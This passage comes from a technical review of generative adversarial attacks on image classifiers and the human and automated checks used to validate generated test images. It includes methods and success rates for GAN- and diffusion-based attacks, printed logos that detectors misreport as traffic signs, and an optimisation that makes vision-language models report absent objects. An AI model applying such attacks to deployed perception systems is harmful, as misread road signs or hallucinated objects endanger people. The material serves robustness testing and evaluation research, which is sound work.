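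As a control, they took samples from the same kind of GAN before tuning, kept those that f misclassified, and had people label them. Only 66% showed the requested digit, so about a third of f's apparent mistakes on ordinary samples were the generator's errors. Tuning raised that figure to 80%, but the number of wrongly drawn digits probably rose too, only more slowly than the number of genuine mistakes by f. Suppose f disagrees with 3% of ordinary samples and 80% of tuned ones. Wrong digits among the disagreements would then make up about 1% of all ordinary samples and 16% of all tuned ones.

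Dunn and colleagues claim that a tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than latent search. A search takes 100 to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and f, while a tuned generator needs one forward pass. The comparison again excludes the time spent on tuning. The method also works with GANs that have no auxiliary classifier, such as BigGAN, which let them attack ImageNet classifiers. An untargeted attack reached a fooling rate above 99% within 40 training steps.

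That last figure is impressive for speed, but image quality suffered badly. Tuning BigGAN for targeted attacks typically lowered the Inception Score from 70 to 12. Some of the drop may have occurred because the attack also confused Inception, the classifier used to compute the score. Without human labels, it is hard to say how many of the ImageNet pictures still showed the requested class.

The method is named for its ability to adapt to defences. Adversarial training soon stops latent search, so Dunn and colleagues tested whether it would also stop their attack. They repeatedly tuned a new generator against f and then trained f on its images. After 30 rounds, a newly tuned generator could still fool f more than 80% of the time. Here too, "fool" means that f's answer differs from the requested label. The human evaluation covered only the attack on the original network. A generator tuned against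 f after 30 rounds of training could well make more images that don't show the requested digit than the one people checked.

### A distribution of failures, or one repeated trick

A latent search returns one image for each starting point, whereas a tuned generator defines a distribution from which a researcher can draw as many failures as needed. This makes it easy to look for patterns, such as whether f fails mostly on slanted sevens. The researcher can also measure the fraction of the tuned generator's images that fool f, though this is not an error rate on real digits.

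A large number of images may reveal only a few kinds of failure. Suppose f classifies any 7 with a small hook at the bottom as a 2. A generator could learn to add that hook to every 7 it draws. The 7s would still differ in slant, width and thickness, but 10,000 of them would reveal only one fault in f. The attack term scores each image separately, so it doesn't give a higher reward for finding a different fault. AT-GAN's distance term preserves the variety among the original digits, but making the same small change to each digit would satisfy it. An ordinary GAN loss gives some protection, because a good discriminator would detect that too many 7s have hooks.

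Latent search has a milder form of this problem. Separate searches can find the same weakness, but they share no trained weights that would push them towards it.

Dunn and colleagues' repeated training suggests that each generator finds a fairly narrow kind of failure. In every round, the classifier learned to classify the latest images almost perfectly, but a generator tuned again from the same starting weights found new failures. A researcher who wants to survey a classifier's faults should tune several generators, ideally retraining the classifier in between, rather than just take more samples from one.

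Wang and colleagues tested whether images AT-GAN made to fool one MNIST classifier would also fool another with a different design. The images fooled the normally trained version of the second classifier 65.3% of the time, but the version trained against PGD only 17.2% of the time. When AT-GAN attacked the PGD-trained version directly, it succeeded 90.0% of the time. So most of the failures seem specific to the network that the generator trained against.

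### Attacks on object detectors

An object detector locates and classifies objects in a scene, so it can also fail by reporting an object that isn't there. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, searched for company-style logos that traffic-sign detectors report as signs. They returned to a fixed generator, adjusting only the latent vector of an existing logo GAN.

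The program places the generated logo on a street scene and runs the detector, which proposes many regions that might contain an object. It then changes z to raise the log probability of the chosen sign class, such as "danger", summed over all the regions, because the regions that will contain the logo aren't known in advance. At each step it also randomly changes the logo's position, size, brightness and sharpness, so the attack doesn't depend on one view. A search succeeds if the detector stays confident for five steps in a row.

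A second term is meant to keep the logo looking natural. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the numbers in z and penalises any departure from the normal distribution used to train the GAN:

L₁ = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

This is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It is a loose check, because a vector with 1 in its first half and −1 in its second half also scores zero, although random sampling would never produce it.

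Kotuliak and colleagues attacked three detectors and report that the logos transferred between them and still worked when printed and viewed from different camera positions. They also found the logos indistinguishable from the GAN's ordinary ones, which is a lower standard than looking like real logos.

The ground truth is simpler here than in digit attacks, because the generator doesn't have to draw a requested class and people only need to agree that the object is not a traffic sign. But if the search produces a logo that is a red triangle with a dark mark in the middle, many drivers might also take it for a warning sign, and it would be hard to call the detector's answer a mistake.

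### Diffusion models

Attackers moved to diffusion models mainly for image quality, which *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes as a weakness of early attacks on GAN latent codes. The many denoising steps also let an attacker intervene during generation. At each step, ScoreAdv denoises the image as usual, then nudges the result to make the target classifier more likely to output the chosen wrong label. It then blends in a reference image with a matching amount of noise and passes the mixture to the next step. Later denoising steps can smooth out unnatural-looking changes, which an attack on a finished image can't do.

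*SCOOTER* tested whether people accept the images produced by three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) and three attacks that change an image's colours. All six edit an existing photograph, so the findings don't directly cover images made from scratch. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small perturbations, and started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

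In the study, 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged only 0.92 in the first experiment, so altered images should be compared with real photographs rather than with the top of the scale. None of the six attacks met the study's standard for imperceptibility, which required a statistical test to show that an attack's images had an average rating within 0.2 points of the real photographs'.

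This test is demanding because participants knew that some images were modified and had to identify the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs before they could start. Someone glancing at one image would notice less. The robust target also forced the attacks to make larger changes. The same attacks might look better against an ordinary ResNet-50, as Dunn and colleagues' digits did against a weaker classifier. Still, the result is good evidence that using a diffusion model doesn't by itself make an attack invisible.

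More realistic images could still have the wrong labels. SCOOTER's definition of an adversarial example requires people to give the altered image the same class as the original, but its participants rated only how modified each image looked. ImageNet has several lizard classes, so a diffusion attack could turn a green lizard into a flawless picture of another species. That image could get a perfect rating for realism, but the classifier would be correct to change the label.

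## Human judgement: are the generated images valid and correctly labelled?

A generator given the label 9 can produce an invalid image, such as a scribble, or a clear 4. The scribble has no correct label, and the target classifier f is correct if it labels the other image 4. A program that only compares f's output with the label given to the generator will usually count a failure in both cases. In studies where people checked such failures, they confirmed between 4% and 100% of them as real, depending on the generator and the dataset.

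### Why apparent failures are often the generator's mistakes

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images of digits, 2% of them have the wrong label, and f misclassifies 1% of the rest. That gives 200 mislabelled images and 98 real errors. If f classifies the mislabelled images correctly, it disagrees with the requested label on all 200, so the program reports 298 failures. A 2% labelling error rate therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the reported failures.

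The better the classifier, the larger the share of apparent failures that are the generator's mistakes. If f misread only 0.1% of the correctly labelled images, it would make about 10 errors, and 95% of the apparent failures would be the generator's mistakes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention a similar result from their earlier work, in which images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if the classifier was good.

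These figures are for random samples. A latent search can reduce the proportions of valid and correctly labelled images further, because it can lower f's confidence in a 9 by opening the loop at the top until the digit really is a 4, or by breaking the digit up into a scribble.

### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella measured both kinds of failure for five tools that generate test images. DeepXplore changes the pixels of an existing image by adding patches or changing the lighting, and DLFuzz does so by adding noise. DeepJanus turns a digit into a drawing made of curves and moves the curves' control points.

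The other two tools use generative models. Sinvad changes the latent vector of BigGAN for ImageNet and of a variational autoencoder (VAE) for digits. A VAE has one network that compresses an image into a short vector and another that rebuilds the image from that vector. Feature Perturbations changes the values inside the first layers of a conditional GAN.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which can't handle photographs and so produced only the MNIST images. To limit the computation, Riccio and Tonella used only one class per task, so every digit was supposed to be a 5 and every ImageNet picture a pizza. They recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them judged each image. For the digits, people chose one of the ten classes or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit".

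The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid, then the percentage of those valid images that still showed the intended class. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label preserved | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label preserved | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
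| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

On MNIST, the two tools with generative models almost always produced a recognisable digit, but nearly half of the valid images no longer showed a 5. For Feature Perturbations, the assessors agreed on 94 of the 100 images and judged 93 valid, and about 50 of those showed a 5. So only about half of the reported failures were confirmed as mistakes by the classifier. For Sinvad on SVHN, about 6 in 100 were confirmed, and the images looked like real house numbers but showed the wrong digits.

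Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. This can only be part of the explanation, because Feature Perturbations also lost more than half of its SVHN labels.

The 50% for DLFuzz on SVHN is odd, because adding faint noise to a photograph of a 5 shouldn't turn it into another digit. House numbers are small and blurred, and some pictures include neighbouring digits, so people may have had trouble reading the original photographs too. Assessors agreed on only 68–76% of the SVHN images, compared with 93–99% on MNIST. Human labels for the unaltered photographs would show how much of the loss DLFuzz caused.

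Using only 5s also limits the result. Acceptance varied widely between digits in Song and colleagues' attack, so a study of a different digit might have produced very different rates.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models under the same search

Riccio and Tonella's tools differ in both how they search and how they make images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used one search method with three kinds of generative model. For the GAN, they used a conditional DCGAN, an early convolutional design, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and BigGAN on ImageNet. Neither is an AC-GAN. For the diffusion model, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each dataset.

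For each model and task, the search began with 100 images and kept only those that the classifier assigned to the intended class. A genetic algorithm then worked on 25 variants of each image's latent vector at a time. In each round, it picked the ten variants for which the classifier favoured the intended class by the smallest margin, combined pairs of them and added random noise. If a round brought no improvement, it doubled the noise. It stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds, and kept every latent number within the range observed in training.

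364 people took part, and two again judged each image. The table shows the results for the larger of two starting noise levels. Each cell gives the number of misclassified images, the number of those that people judged valid, and the number of these valid images that showed the intended class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
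| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

People confirmed 44% of the GAN's apparent failures on MNIST, 18% on SVHN and 7% on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model did worse than the GAN on digits and much better on photographs, with 4% confirmed on SVHN and 86% for pizza. A newer generator is therefore not always a better source of test images. Maryam and colleagues note that their diffusion model was first trained on colour pictures and had to be adapted to grey digits, which may have hurt its results on MNIST.

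Only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting images of teddy bears were usable, so its high rate of valid failures on ImageNet is not much help.

Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. But their counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven. The difference is 32, so they may have reported the difference as a ratio.

They also found no clear evidence that larger steps through the latent space make images less valid or their labels less accurate across all the models. The diffusion model on SVHN looks like an exception: people confirmed 15 of 66 apparent failures with the smaller starting noise, but only 4 of 95 with the larger. For the GAN on MNIST, the larger noise lowered the confirmed share from 63% to 44% but raised the number of confirmed failures from 5 to 42, because the search with smaller noise rarely fooled the classifier.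 Someone collecting failures might still prefer the larger noise if they could pay people to sort the results.

These validity rates are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. Maryam and colleagues' percentages are shares of all misclassified images, so images on which the two assessors disagreed lower the valid share. If Riccio and Tonella had counted that way, the valid share for Feature Perturbations would have been 93% instead of 99% on MNIST, and 61% instead of 81% on SVHN. Those shares are still well above the GAN's 70% and 36% in the later benchmark, which used different classifiers and a different search.

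### DiffGAN's filters and the manual check

Human checking is slow and expensive, so some methods remove bad images automatically before anyone looks at them. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches a GAN's latent space for images that two classifiers label differently, and uses the GAN's own discriminator as a filter. The filter only has to check validity, because the method does not compare either classifier's label with a requested label.

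After the search, the program first discards images that the discriminator rates as unrealistic. It then compares each remaining image with the most similar real training image using SSIM, a similarity score based on brightness, contrast and structure, and discards any that score below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose this cut-off after labelling 1,000 generated images by hand and finding that the invalid ones consistently scored below 40%.

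Three evaluators checked samples of 377 to 384 DiffGAN images and judged 9–20% invalid on MNIST, depending on the pair of classifiers, and 22–29% invalid on CIFAR-10. If the earlier pattern had held for images from the search, almost no invalid ones would have passed the cut-off. The cut-off may have failed because the search is designed to find images on which two classifiers disagree, and many of these could be blends of two digits. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 can still be structurally close to a real 4.

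DiffGAN produced valid images more often than DRfuzz, an older tool that alters existing images and filters them with a discriminator alone. On MNIST, 80–91% of DiffGAN's images were valid, compared with 75–82% of DRfuzz's. It is unclear how much the similarity score contributed, because the two tools also make their images in different ways.

Neither filter would solve the label problem for an AC-GAN. If the generator is asked for a 9 and produces a clear 4, the image would pass both filters because it looks realistic and closely resembles real 4s. The discriminator is also poorly suited to assessing its own generator's images, because the generator was trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

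Another part of the DiffGAN study shows that the validity rate depends on who judges the images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues sent 1,200 DiffGAN images for each of the four MNIST pairs to a professional labelling company, whose staff labelled each image as a digit or as invalid. They rejected between 3 and 34 images per set, or less than 3%. The three evaluators had rejected 9–20% of images made by the same method, though in longer runs. The evaluators' criteria required them to reject even blends of two digits and incomplete digits, which the company's staff may have labelled as the nearest digit. Aghababaeyan and colleagues then checked 1,000 of the company's labels and found no errors. Both sets of judgements may be reasonable despite the different rejection rates.

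### What human labels leave open

Some images have no single correct label. Suppose 60% of people read an image as a 9 and 40% read it as a 4. A majority vote of five people, the method Song and colleagues used, would label it 9 about 68% of the time. If the generator was asked for a 9 and f outputs 4, the image would therefore count as a confirmed classifier failure in about two studies out of three and as a generator mistake in the rest. A study that keeps only images on which two people agree would discard this one 48% of the time. When the two people did agree, they would choose 9 in 69% of cases. Recording how the votes split would be more informative than either rule, because a classifier that gives the less popular of two plausible readings has made a minor mistake at most.

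The answer options also affect the result. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella offered only the intended class, the class f had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Listing f's prediction could make people notice a resemblance they would otherwise have missed. If a digit survey had no option for invalid images, people would have to name a digit for every scribble, so every scribble would count as valid.

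In one public set of altered CIFAR-10 images, labellers saw each picture for at most 200 milliseconds before deciding whether it showed a car. People with more time might recognise more of the damaged images.

For specialised images, ordinary people may not be able to judge the label. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with photographs of power-grid equipment from South Korea, to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow to imitate Canadian weather. Two labellers with about three hours of training could spot distorted pictures and objects that didn't belong, but they disagreed on about 13% of the images, which the researchers dropped. The labellers also couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the change, although the classifier's purpose was to detect such defects. Experts from the company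 that supplied the photographs had to review every image the labellers had passed.

Even if experts unanimously agree on an image's label, the image may never occur in use. Riccio and Tonella separate validity from realism, since a digitally altered photograph of a dog can look very unnatural and still be recognisable as an animal. They consider the pixel-changing tools more relevant to security than to everyday performance, because cameras rarely produce such corruptions unless they malfunction. For a program that reads handwritten postcodes, five people agreeing that an image shows a 9 is no evidence that anyone writes a 9 like that, which only a collection of real handwriting could show.

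### Automated validators and model judges

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs meant to replace human validity checks. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training images, then measure how well it reconstructs a new image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data and therefore invalid. Both programs reject images whose reconstruction error is above a threshold, but they set that threshold differently. DAIV uses a second dataset as examples of invalid images, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle, which needs no invalid examples, fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, here 0.01%.

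The two programs agreed with people on 78% of images on average, almost entirely by accepting images that people also judged valid. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the tools with generative models, produced 26 images that people agreed were invalid, and both programs accepted all 26. On ImageNet, the programs accepted every image from every tool, so their 87% agreement with people is just the share of images that people judged valid.

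The errors on other images show that the programs can reject valid images for looking unusual. DeepJanus made black-and-white house numbers, and both programs rejected all 46 that people had judged valid, because the real photographs are in colour. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, SelfOracle accepted all 18 invalid ones and rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones. Some of DeepXplore's lighting changes had made images almost entirely black or white, which may be easy for a VAE to rebuild, while a readable digit on a grey background is unlike anything in MNIST. Since the programs look only for unusual images, they also can't detect a clear 4 with the label 9.

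Ghobari and colleagues used 13 measures of similarity between each altered image and its original to train a small classifier that predicts validity. When a prediction is uncertain, a person judges the image and the classifier is retrained on the answer. This method was right on 97% of images on average, well ahead of two single-measure methods given the same amount of human labelling, one of which uses VAE reconstruction.

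The method still needs a lot of human work. On the CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 49% of the set to reach 96% accuracy, and 82% to reach 99%. Ghobari and colleagues count the human labels as correct, so at the 96% level all the errors are among the images the program labelled, and it gets about 8% of those wrong. The method also needs an original image for comparison, which an AC-GAN image doesn't have.

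General measures of image quality can't replace human judgement either. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators (2025)* warns that measures of naturalness can contradict each other, because each captures a different aspect of an image. *XMutant* (2025), a test generator, uses SelfOracle to check its images but also has people judge both validity and label preservation. For film reviews, its automated check uses ChatGPT, which answers "positive", "negative" or "invalid". Because the answers varied, the researchers asked five times for each review and averaged the results.

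Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, could do the same for images, and unlike a VAE they can check the label. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a picture matches its text. One is to have a strong model judge the match. The other is to use a model such as CLIP, which converts both into vectors and scores how closely they match. A test of a digit generator could compare each image with "a handwritten 9" and the same phrase for the other digits.

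But such a judge is also a classifier, and it may make some of the same mistakes as f. In the earlier example, 98 of f's 298 apparent failures were real errors. If the judge misclassified 40 of those 98 images in the same way as f, those 40 would be wrongly counted as generator errors, leaving only 58 of f's errors. The overlap could be large in a search, which selects images that are hard to classify.

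A model's judgements can also depend on details that should make no difference. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, gave 13 vision-language models 200 sentences containing a phrase with both a literal and a figurative meaning, and asked which was intended. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the models' labels, and a picture of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the labels moved towards the meaning in the picture. Overall agreement with human annotators was the same with either picture or none.

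The effect was smaller but still present in the seven models that had passed a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. Omar and colleagues conclude that whether a model passes such a test depends partly on the set-up used. Judging sentences is a different task from reading digits, so these percentages don't apply to image validity. The results still suggest that a researcher should compare a model judge with people on images from the actual search, and repeat the comparison if the prompt or layout changes.

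## Experiments that tell a classifier's faults from a generator's

A generated digit can be a misleading test of a classifier even when people agree on what it shows. Suppose an AC-GAN leaves a faint grey grid over its digits. People ignore the grid and see a 7, but the target classifier f outputs 2. The image is by definition an unrestricted adversarial example, and f has made a real mistake. But if the grid caused the mistake, f might correctly classify the same 7 written on paper, and we would learn little about how it handles handwriting.

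*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of why text-to-image models make poor training data, cites earlier evidence that barely noticeable traces left by a generator, called generator artefacts, can damage the details that distinguish similar classes. To locate the damage, it compares classifiers that receive only part of the information in an image. One receives a depth map, which keeps an object's shape but drops its texture. Another receives patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which preserve texture without the overall shape. If generated images do worse than real ones only in the patch test, texture is the likely problem.

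Human labels can't separate a classifier's faults from a generator's, because they record only what the image shows. To separate them, an experiment has to remove or replace the generator while keeping the image's content the same.

### A dataset with an exact generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a task in which the generator makes no errors. They described it using the data manifold, the set of images that a task can produce. This set is usually a tiny fraction of all possible images, since most combinations of pixel values look like static.

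The FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts, drawn at the same size as MNIST digits. A program applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scale and rotation to each letter in each font, with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. The class, font and transformation completely determine the image, so they serve the same purpose as an AC-GAN's label and latent vector. Any allowed combination of them produces a genuine member of the dataset. The process is also differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to search over these inputs.

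Nobody knows the exact manifold for handwriting, clothes or faces, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it for EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA using VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN adds a GAN's discriminator to a VAE. The encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from them so that it matches the original and the discriminator classifies it as real. The researchers trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that changing the ten numbers for a 5 should give another 5.

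Their search starts from a real test image x with label y. It finds the image's latent vector z, then looks for a change ζ that raises f's loss:

max_ζ L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with |ζ_i| ≤ 0.3

Here dec is the decoder or, on FONTS, the exact process that draws the letters. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example if f misclassifies it and y is still its most probable label under the true data distribution.

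### Failures on and off the manifold

On FONTS, the search found letters that the classifier f misread after their position, angle or shape changed. Generator artefacts can't explain these failures, because the generator is exact. This is good evidence that a latent search can find the classifier's own faults.

The evidence from the VAE-GANs is less clear. When Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN on FONTS instead of the exact process, the failures mostly involved changes in boldness or fine detail. Some letters, including an irregular A, were not strictly part of the dataset. On CelebA, most of the images were not very realistic. The generator therefore affects which failures a search finds and how far anyone can trust them.

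They also tested whether on-manifold failures behave like ordinary mistakes. They trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked 2,500 test images. As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. The relationship between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the quality of the VAE-GANs.

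They conclude that on-manifold failures are simply generalisation errors. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because two different weaknesses could both shrink with more data. The better argument is that searching the manifold finds only misread letters that could also have appeared in the test set.

By contrast, PGD, which made small changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, succeeded about as often against accurate networks as against inaccurate ones, except where the networks had adversarial training. Against simple fully connected networks, its success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error. More data therefore helped the networks classify more letters correctly but didn't make them more resistant to small pixel changes. The attacks on certified networks showed that a network can resist such changes and still misclassify new digits.

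Stutz and colleagues also measured how far the PGD images were from the manifold. For each altered letter on FONTS, they searched for the nearest image of the same letter in the same font, and almost always got the original back. The perturbations were therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Random noise would be too, because only six numbers control the transformation of a letter in a given font, and a random change to 784 pixels has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along any six directions. The measurement shows that PGD images lie outside the task, but not that this is why they fool the network.

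### Later tests and objections

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object to Stutz and colleagues' assumption that each class has a separate manifold, because a handwritten 7 and 1 can be indistinguishable. FONTS probably has the same problem, since an H turned on its side can look like an I with serifs. Some of the failures could therefore be letters that no reader could classify reliably.

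Kindermans and Staats's own dataset, Squiggles, avoids this problem. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the true label from the curve's coordinates, so it can recompute the label after every change to the latent vector. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet on 66 million of these images, and it classified 98.75% of the test images correctly. They then attacked it in latent space, trying nine limits on the size of the change. The most effective of these attacks lowered accuracy only to 94.8%, while a pixel attack whose changes are very hard to see lowered it to 12.86%.

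The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on difficult curves, which Kindermans and Staats consider excusable. Ordinary test errors were also often borderline. A tiny latent change could alter the true label for 53% of them, compared with 6% of all test images. This supports the claim that on-manifold failures resemble ordinary errors, and suggests that a very well-trained classifier makes few blatant errors. Most classifiers are trained on much less data. With about 33,000 training images, the same network reached only 89.35% accuracy.

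The 94.8% probably overstates the network's safety, because the search wasn't well suited to finding errors. It pushed the network away from the original label, but large changes often altered the true label too, so the network's new answer was correct. The bound by Fawzi and colleagues suggests that the search missed many errors. With a test error of 1.25%, and after an adjustment for the latent numbers that are uniform instead of normal, the bound implies that over a third of starting points are within 4.8 units of a curve that the network misreads. That was the largest distance Kindermans and Staats tried, yet the search produced a misread curve from at most 5.2% of starting points.

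Another objection is that on-manifold failures may not be rare. Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to produce than pixel perturbations, but *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. These results may not conflict, because success rates depend on how far each attack is allowed to go, and there is no natural way to match a distance in latent space to one in pixels. Images from a learned generator may also lie off the true manifold.

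Larger changes can also make the original label wrong. In an example from *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), an attack restricted to an approximation of the manifold coloured the plane in a CIFAR-10 picture and shortened its wings to make the network classify it as a bird. An off-manifold attack on the same picture added only low-level noise and stayed closer to the original.

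### Reconstructing real images

Most tasks have no exact generator, but researchers can estimate how much an imperfect one affects the classifier f. They take real test images with known labels, find the latent vector that reproduces each image most closely, and generate a copy from it. Then they compare f's accuracy on the originals with its accuracy on the copies. The two accuracies would be equal if the generator were ideal.

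Chai, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021), while testing whether varied copies of a photograph help a network classify it. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN without an auxiliary classifier. For faces, cars and cats, an encoder first estimated the latent vector, and an optimiser then took 500 steps to reduce the difference between copy and original, both in pixels and in LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features. This took 30 to 45 seconds per image.

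The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. A smile classifier was right on 93.6% of real faces, 93.4% of the copies, and 92.2% of the images produced from the encoder's initial estimates. On CIFAR-10, with a class-conditional StyleGAN2 and a shorter optimisation, accuracy fell from 95.04% to 84.68%, so the error rate roughly tripled. Testing that classifier only on generated images would substantially underestimate its accuracy on real ones.

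Some of the loss comes from content the generator fails to reproduce. Chai and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 struggled with text, large headwear, complex backgrounds and unusual poses. It also couldn't reproduce the details that identify a car's make and model, so they sorted cars into only three types, such as SUV and sedan. A classifier that had to name the car's model would do badly on the copies because they lack those details.

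Suppose f misclassifies 20 of 1,000 real digits (2%) and 90 of their reconstructions (9%). The reconstruction process causes the extra 7 percentage points, since f is the same network and the digits were meant to stay the same. Artefacts may not explain the whole increase, because reconstruction can also change which digit an image shows. Suppose people label the reconstructions and find that 30 of the 90 now show a different digit, and f gives those 30 the same labels as people do. Then only 60 of the 90 are real errors. The altered digits account for 3 of the 7 points, and the other 4 come from artefacts or from milder changes to the content, such as a fainter top bar on a 7.

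The 7 points are also a net figure. If reconstruction corrected 10 of the 20 original errors by removing an odd stroke from those digits, it must have caused 80 new ones. Comparing the results for each original image and its reconstruction would reveal this.

Retraining f can help show whether it fails because of artefacts or because the reconstructions lost content. If training f on some reconstructions restores its accuracy on others, the digits were still readable and f was just unfamiliar with the artefacts. When Chai and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier on reconstructions, its overall accuracy fell, which they took as a sign that the reconstructions didn't preserve the class well enough.

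Reconstruction can also hide a classifier's fault. When Chai and colleagues used PGD and two other pixel attacks to fool the smile classifier, reconstructing the altered faces restored much of its accuracy. The generator apparently couldn't reproduce the added noise, which fits the finding that such perturbations leave the manifold. A generator might likewise remove an unusual pen stroke that f misreads.

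A small gap doesn't show that images from a latent search are free of generator faults either. Reconstructions stay close to real images, but a search can move into parts of the latent space where the generator produces poor images. StyleGAN2 reconstructions may also be better than its ordinary samples, because the optimiser can fit a separate latent vector for each group of layers.

### A second generator

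In the earlier example, the classifier f misreads 7s with a small hook at the bottom. If the researcher has seen this only with generated 7s, they can train a second generator independently, preferably with a different design, and use it to draw hooked 7s. If f misreads these too, a quirk of the first generator is unlikely to be the cause. This control doesn't rule out artefacts that both generators produce, which are more likely if the generators share a design or training data.

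Kindermans and Staats used two programs that draw curves from different formulas. A network trained on the first program's curves scored 98.75% on new curves from that program and 98.72% on curves from the second, so it hadn't learned to depend on the first program's quirks. A network trained on the second program's curves scored 98.95% on new curves from that program but 97.59% on curves from the first. They suggest that the first program's curves are more varied or complex, so a lower score on a second generator's images doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the first generator's artefacts.

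Chai and colleagues repeated their face experiment with a smaller StyleGAN and another reconstruction method. They measured how much the generated copies helped to classify each of 40 facial attributes. The gains from the two set-ups had a correlation of 0.69, so they shared about half their variance. Both generators belong to the StyleGAN family, and a different kind of model would have provided a stronger check.

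### Other classifiers

The researcher can also give the same images to other classifiers. If they label a hooked 7 as people do, artefacts have not made the image unreadable to networks in general, but f could still be unusually sensitive to an artefact that does not affect the others. An independent ResNet labelled most digits from the AC-GAN attack as people did.

If every classifier mislabels a generated image, the image may be hard to classify, or it may contain an artefact that causes errors in any network trained on real images. Human labels can't show which, because people may not notice the artefact.

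Classifiers rarely agree completely. When Stutz and colleagues made images to fool one network and tried them on another, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less. Both their on-manifold and pixel attacks became much less effective, so poor transfer between classifiers isn't a reliable sign that the generator is at fault.

### Real images with the same weakness

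The most convincing control is to test the classifier on real images that have the suspected feature. If it fails on those too, generator artefacts can't be the explanation.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on generated images and then on real ones. The classifier was based on CLIP and picks the class whose name best matches the picture. They optimised the inputs of a diffusion model to make images that CLIP assigned confidently to a class and a conventional classifier did not. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It made the same mistakes on similar real images retrieved from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images.

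The same three researchers later automated the process on a much larger scale. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, their program started from 50 text prompts and optimised a diffusion model's input to minimise

−log p(model answers "yes") − log(1 − p(detector finds the object))

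The first term rewards images that the model labels as, say, a leopard. The second uses a separate object detector to penalize images that actually show a leopard.

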